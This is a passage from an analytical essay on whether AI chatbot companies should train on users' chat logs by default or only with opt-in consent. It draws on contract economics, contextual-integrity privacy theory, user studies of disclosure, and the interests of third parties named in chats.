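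People differ in how much they mind. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that people who turn to chatbots for emotional support vary widely in how much they know about data practices and how concerned they are. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 13 of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support regarded unwanted sharing with employers, insurers or other third parties as a prime concern, and the other eight did not. If the woman with the numb hand already wrote a public blog about her husband's illness, her question would reveal little new.

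These differences are a good reason to let people choose, but they don't settle what the default should be. Under either opt-in or opt-out, users who know about the setting can decide whether to contribute. The argument is stronger against a rule like Maryland's, under which a user's consent can't authorise most training on her sensitive chats.

Competition works when buyers can judge what they are buying. Hospitals and banks negotiate contracts that keep their chats out of training, and chatbot companies compete to offer those contracts. But consumers can't tell whether a company keeps such a promise. George Akerlof described the result in a 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so the honest sellers leave the market. Anthropic's history fits this pattern. Its opt-in rule presumably didn't attract enough consumers to be worth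 keeping, and the company moved towards its rivals' terms in 2025. Meta's Incognito Chat shows that some competition on privacy survives, but only as a special mode.

A strict default loses benefits because it excludes many people who have nothing sensitive to protect. Even Solove (2024), who criticizes privacy law's use of consent at length in *Murky Consent*, accepts that some people want to trade their data for discounts and that the law should respect this. Opt-in still allows that trade, and it gives companies a reason to offer discounts that they don't have under opt-out. A company that wanted more volunteers could offer a cheaper subscription to people who agree, within the limits that laws like the GDPR place on such bargains.

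### Contributions to a shared product

The argument that chats improve a shared product is the one most specific to AI. Suppose that training on one woman's chats brings a total benefit *B* to all users and the company, of which she receives only a small part, *b*. It costs her *c* in lost privacy and costs the other people named in her chats *t*. Training is worthwhile overall if:

*B* > *c* + *t*

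If she thinks only of herself, however, she will agree if:

*b* > *c*

Because *b* is tiny, she may refuse even when her chats would help strangers more than they would harm anyone. Making contribution the default corrects this. Some countries take the same approach to organ donation by presuming that people are willing to donate. For a question about a spreadsheet formula, *c* is close to zero and *t* is zero, so almost any benefit would justify training.

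Under the same formula, the argument fails when the harm to her husband outweighs everybody's gain, because she ignores *t* as well as the benefit to strangers and may still agree. Much of *B* also goes to the company, which owns the model, charges for it and can withdraw it. The case for a presumption in favour of contributing would be stronger if the resulting model were open for anyone to download. OpenAI's label "Improve the model for everyone" appeals to a common good, but users don't share ownership of the model. The size of *B* is also unclear.

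### The case for default protection

The opposing argument begins with what users can't know or control:

- Users can't weigh later uses of their data that they don't know about.
- Conversations name other people, who never agreed to anything.
- Training is hard to reverse.
- Information should flow in the way that its context leads people to expect.
- Therefore the law should bar training until the company has met a condition stricter than the user's silence.

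Daniel Solove, an American law professor, gives the standard account of the first problem in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012). He uses "privacy self-management" to mean giving people rights and leaving them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves. He argues that this can't work, even in principle. Too many companies hold data for anyone to manage each of them, much of the harm comes from combining small pieces of data over time, and nobody can judge a disclosure without knowing its later uses.

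The number of companies matters less for chatbots, since many people use only one or two. But a single chatbot can combine the details a person reveals. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 240 people profiled in a US national health survey, each chatting about their troubles. They told the model to treat personal details as private and to deflect sensitive questions. Another model then read each conversation and tried to reconstruct the profile. It could recover 33–41% of the 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and use of medication. Where it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and longer conversations were not the main source of disclosure.

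The people in these conversations were simulated, and a model may hint at its assigned profile more than a person would. A chat about someone's troubles also, unsurprisingly, reveals something about their mental health. But Wang and colleagues found a comparable amount of disclosure in real counselling transcripts. Their result is about what someone holding a log can infer, and training a model doesn't itself produce a profile of anyone. It is better evidence that users can't tell how much they have disclosed, which they would need to know to weigh any use of their logs.

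Supporters of user choice can answer that people often make serious decisions in ignorance, as when patients consent to operations they barely understand. Nissenbaum replies that medical consent works because the patient can rely on the surgeon's training, licensing boards, professional codes and oversight by colleagues, whereas online, consent has to "carry the entire weight of expectation". Her reply suggests that consent to training could be improved by having an independent body check a company's filters and test its models for memorised chats. Users could then reasonably agree without understanding the filters or the tests.

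### People who never agreed

John Stuart Mill, a founder of the liberal defence of choice whom Solove quotes, limited that freedom to the part of a person's life that affects only himself, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". The woman's own symptom falls within that limit, but her husband's diagnosis doesn't. Chats like hers are common. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that people identify others as well as themselves in real ChatGPT logs.

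She still does nothing wrong by asking. People often discuss their relatives' illnesses with friends and doctors, and a husband would usually want his wife to get good advice. But the company needs a separate justification for using his details for another purpose.

Opt-in provides no such justification, because his wife still makes the decision. Fewer chats would enter training, so fewer third parties would be affected, but this man would be protected only if his wife refused. His situation supports measures that apply whatever she chooses, such as excluding health conversations or training with differential privacy.

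*Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, models a related effect in a market where one person's data reveals something about others. If the husband's sister and colleagues have already discussed his illness with a chatbot, he gains less by keeping it to himself. Each disclosure weakens other people's reasons to hold back, and the company can obtain data for less than would compensate the people it describes. The model is theoretical and concerns what a platform can learn about individuals, so it would apply to chat logs mainly where a company used them for profiling, and more weakly where it used them only for training.

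### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Agreeing to training by mistake is worse than refusing by mistake. A user who refuses can turn the setting on later, but one who agrees and then regrets it can't remove her chat from models already trained.

Economists value this difference with a standard method that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed in 1974 for decisions such as flooding a valley. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on the woman's chats gives her better answers worth $1 to her. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that something will happen within a year, such as her husband applying for a job where his illness matters, that makes the training cost her $20.

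| Decision | Expected value to her |
|---|---|
| Train now | $1 − (10% × $20) = −$1 |
| Never train | $0 |
| Wait a year, then train only if nothing has happened | 90% × $1 = $0.90 |

Waiting is best because it keeps both options open. The example supports a delay before training more directly than it supports opt-in. The EDPB has suggested such a delay as a safeguard, and it would burden a company less than losing most of its contributors. But waiting helps only if she knows about training and acts before the delay ends. If she never finds the setting, an opt-out rule with a one-year delay still lets the company train on her conversations, a year later.

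Irreversibility is also less serious for chats than for valleys, because companies keep replacing their models. The argument matters most for rare and identifiable details, which users may not recognise as such when they type them.

### What the context leads people to expect

Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposed a different test, in which privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. It describes each flow by the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Patients accept a doctor telling a specialist about their condition, but would be shocked if the doctor sold the same facts to a marketing company.

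In the woman's chat, she is the sender, the chatbot company is the recipient, and her husband is part of the subject. The implied terms are that the company will use the diagnosis to answer her. Training adds new recipients, such as annotators and perhaps strangers who use a later model. On this description, training breaks the norms under which she spoke.

The description depends on which setting a chatbot resembles. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis describes the theory's two steps for new technologies. The analyst first finds a similar older setting, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries. If the new flow of information departs from that setting's norms, it is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves the setting's purposes or wider moral values. A chatbot could resemble a doctor's surgery, a library, a conversation with a friend,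 or a customer helpline, where callers are used to hearing that the company may record them for training purposes. Even if a court chose the surgery, the company could argue that learning from patients' cases serves medicine, as it does in teaching hospitals. The best reply is that hospitals do this under confidentiality rules that chatbot companies don't have.

Diamantis, a law professor, predicts that judges applying a legal test this open would favour companies, which have more money for lawyers and appear in court repeatedly. Diamantis also allows that every other theory of privacy may be worse. The Cologne court's decision on Meta gives the prediction some support, since the judges helped the company by comparing it to a search engine.

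Survey evidence supports only part of Nissenbaum's theory. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* showed each of 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their conversations. The scenarios varied in recipient, purpose (including training future AI models), type of content and several other details. Asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing personal details made people more accepting. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company had no detectable effect, and neither did the purpose, although the theory predicts that both should matter. The scenarios described sharing chats with another organisation, so they provide little evidence about a company training its own model, but the results suggest that people care more about how a company handles their chats than about why it wants them.

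Expectations can also change to match practice. If every chatbot company trains on conversations by default for ten years, most people may come to expect it, and a test based on expectations alone would allow the practice because it was common. Nissenbaum's second step, which judges the practice against moral values and the purposes of the setting, exists partly to prevent this.

### What economics says about the starting rule

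If bargaining were free, the default wouldn't affect which chats a company trained on. Ronald Coase made the general point in 1960. Suppose the woman's chat is worth $2 to the company and training on it would do her $5 of harm. Under opt-in, the company would offer her up to $2 and she would refuse. Under opt-out, she would pay the company between $2 and $5 not to train on it. The chat stays out of training either way, and the rule affects only whether she has to pay.

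Nobody bargains over a $2 chat, because reading the notice and finding the switch costs more than that in time. A lawmaker therefore has to compare the mistakes each default makes. In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million users, the default decided the outcome for 8 million people with sensitive chats and 67.5 million others. Let *H* be the average harm from training on one of the sensitive group's chats against their wishes, and *V* the average value lost by leaving out one of the others. Opt-out does less damage if:

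67.5*V* > 8*H*, or *H* < 8.4*V*

Opt-in is better if *H*, the harm to each sensitive user, is more than about eight times *V*, the value each ordinary contributor adds. Nobody has measured either. *V* is probably very small. *H* is probably small for most people and large for a few, and it should include harm to people like the husband. The calculation assumes that everyone in the sensitive group would mind and nobody else would. Sorting chats by sensitivity would avoid much of the trade-off.

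In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner gave a different reason for choosing a default. They argued that the law should sometimes set a term that one party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal what it knows in order to change it. They called this a penalty default. Their example was an 1854 English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the court refused to make him pay for the mill's lost profits. Under that rule, a miller with a lot at stake has a reason to tell the carrier in advance.

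If a company could train on chat logs only with the user's agreement, it would have to tell users about training. Under opt-out, it has an incentive not to tell them, because any user who learns about the opt-out setting might use it. Janger and Schwartz made a similar point about bank notices in 2002, objecting that opt-out leaves the burden of bargaining on the party who knows less.

The burden belongs with the company, even though one could see opt-out as a penalty default that makes users reveal their own private information. Only the woman knows how much she minds, but she can't object to something she hasn't heard of, while the company can inform all its users with one screen.

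*A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar 2009) offers a rival theory that could support opt-out. It considers filling some gaps in contracts with the terms that the stronger party would have won. This makes sense for terms such as the price, where one side's gain is the other's loss and no term is best for both together. If chats are part of the price of a chatbot, the company's stronger bargaining position would justify opt-out. But training also benefits and harms people outside the contract, so the two parties are not merely dividing a fixed sum. The contract also has no gap to fill, because the company already wrote a term on training.

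### When the company designs the way out

A penalty default makes a company disclose information only if the company can't easily escape the default. The overdraft rule led to many conversations between banks and customers but little accurate information. A chatbot company has even more control than a bank over how it asks. *Engagement-Optimized Care* found that the options companies offered determined what users could do to protect themselves, regardless of how much they knew or worried.

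Ayres addresses this problem in *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), which discusses "altering rules," the conditions for leaving a default. For chat logs, such rules could fix the wording of the question, require two equally prominent buttons with neither preselected, and limit how often a company may ask again. Apple's tracking prompt worked this way because Apple, rather than the apps that wanted the data, wrote it. An opt-in law without altering rules would let the company design its own prompt, and the legal default might then make little difference.

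*Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024) recommends judging such screens by a method courts already use in contract law. In *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), a US court asked whether the screen made users aware that they were accepting terms, whether those terms were easy to find, whether the act of agreeing hid their importance, and whether the company had drawn attention to any terms that changed consumers' usual rights. The court put the burden of proof on the company.

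Anthropic's 2025 pop-up would do well on the first two questions, since it announced new terms and put the training switch on the same screen. It would probably do badly on the third, because the "Accept" button was much more prominent than the switch. It could do well or badly on the fourth, because it mentioned training, but only in small print.

### The objection that opt-in is no better

In *Murky Consent*, Solove argues that opt-in has the same faults as notice and consent, though he thinks it clearly better. People who click "agree" usually understand no more than people who do nothing, and constant requests wear them out. He adds that opt-in can make matters worse, because recorded consent may embolden a company to do more with the data, while a company that has only a user's silence knows its position is weak and may act cautiously.

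Solove would keep consent but treat it as a weak licence. A company would have to ask in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks. He gives the example of AI training, where many privacy laws let a company add a sentence to a notice or make people accept a disclosure, which many would do. Solove thinks neither method should be enough if people don't reasonably expect their data to be used for training.

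His worry about constant requests is weaker for chatbots than for cookies. Someone who uses two chatbots would get two requests about training, not thousands, although the number will grow as shops and banks add their own chatbots. Opt-in's mistakes affect people who click "agree" without thinking, whereas opt-out's affect everyone who does nothing, which was almost everybody in the German experiment with cookie banners.

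The evidence on whether consent emboldens companies is mixed. The six developers that King and colleagues studied treat users' silence as permission, and this hasn't made them noticeably cautious. But when users agree to training, Anthropic also keeps their chats for much longer, which is a clear example of what Solove fears.

Elvy shares much of Solove's criticism but thinks the law can make consent more meaningful. She also objects to matching the method of consent to the risk, because it is unclear what counts as high risk. This is even harder to judge for chat logs, because a user sets her training preference once, before she or the company knows whether she will ask about recipes or a numb hand. Requiring strong consent for everything would bring back the tedious requests Solove warns about. Asking again when a classifier detects a health question would match the risk better, but it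 would interrupt someone who is already worried.

Notices may be worth keeping even if hardly any users read them. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that disclosures have value even when consent fails. Researchers, journalists and regulators read them, and most of what the public knows about training defaults comes from people who read the notices.

Solove would not abandon consent altogether, because the government would then have to decide how people may share their data in countless situations. This is a serious objection to a general ban, but a weaker one to a rule about one use by a small number of companies. It hardly applies to rules that protect the husband, since they don't stop him from doing anything. Solove points to medicines, where a regulator removes the unsafe ones and patients choose among the rest. A comparable rule for chatbots could require filtering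 and exclude sensitive chats from training, then let users decide about everything else.

### Where each justification holds

In most chatbots, users lose little by refusing once they have found the switch, but *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) cites several studies showing that people find ChatGPT's opt-out hard to discover or use effectively. Gemini users who refuse also lose their saved history. Leaving a service is a larger sacrifice, especially for people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist or a doctor.

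Neither regime lets users check whether a company has kept a chat out of training. Default protection can give a regulator the power to inspect the company's records, but this helps only if the regulator uses that power. The table applies these points and the earlier ones to the usual justification for each regime.

| Feature of chat logs | Notice and consent | Default protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeability:** many users don't know about training, and nobody has published the risk for a single private chat | Holds for informed users with ordinary chats; fails for those who don't know | Holds for people who do nothing; fails if a hurried tap counts as agreement |
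| **Third parties:** chats describe people who never saw a notice | Fails, because a user can choose only for herself | Holds for filters and limits on sensitive chats; fails for opt-in alone |
| **Reversibility:** a company can delete a log but can't reliably remove what a model learned | Holds until training starts, and for later models; fails for models already trained | Holds, most strongly for rare personal details; a delay before training gives part of the benefit |
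| **Cost of refusing:** low once the user finds the switch, unless she loses other features | Holds for users who know about the switch; fails for the rest | Holds for inattentive users, but loses willing contributors |
| **Verifiability:** outsiders can't see which chats a company used | Fails, because users can't reward or punish what they can't see | Holds only if a regulator inspects the company's records |
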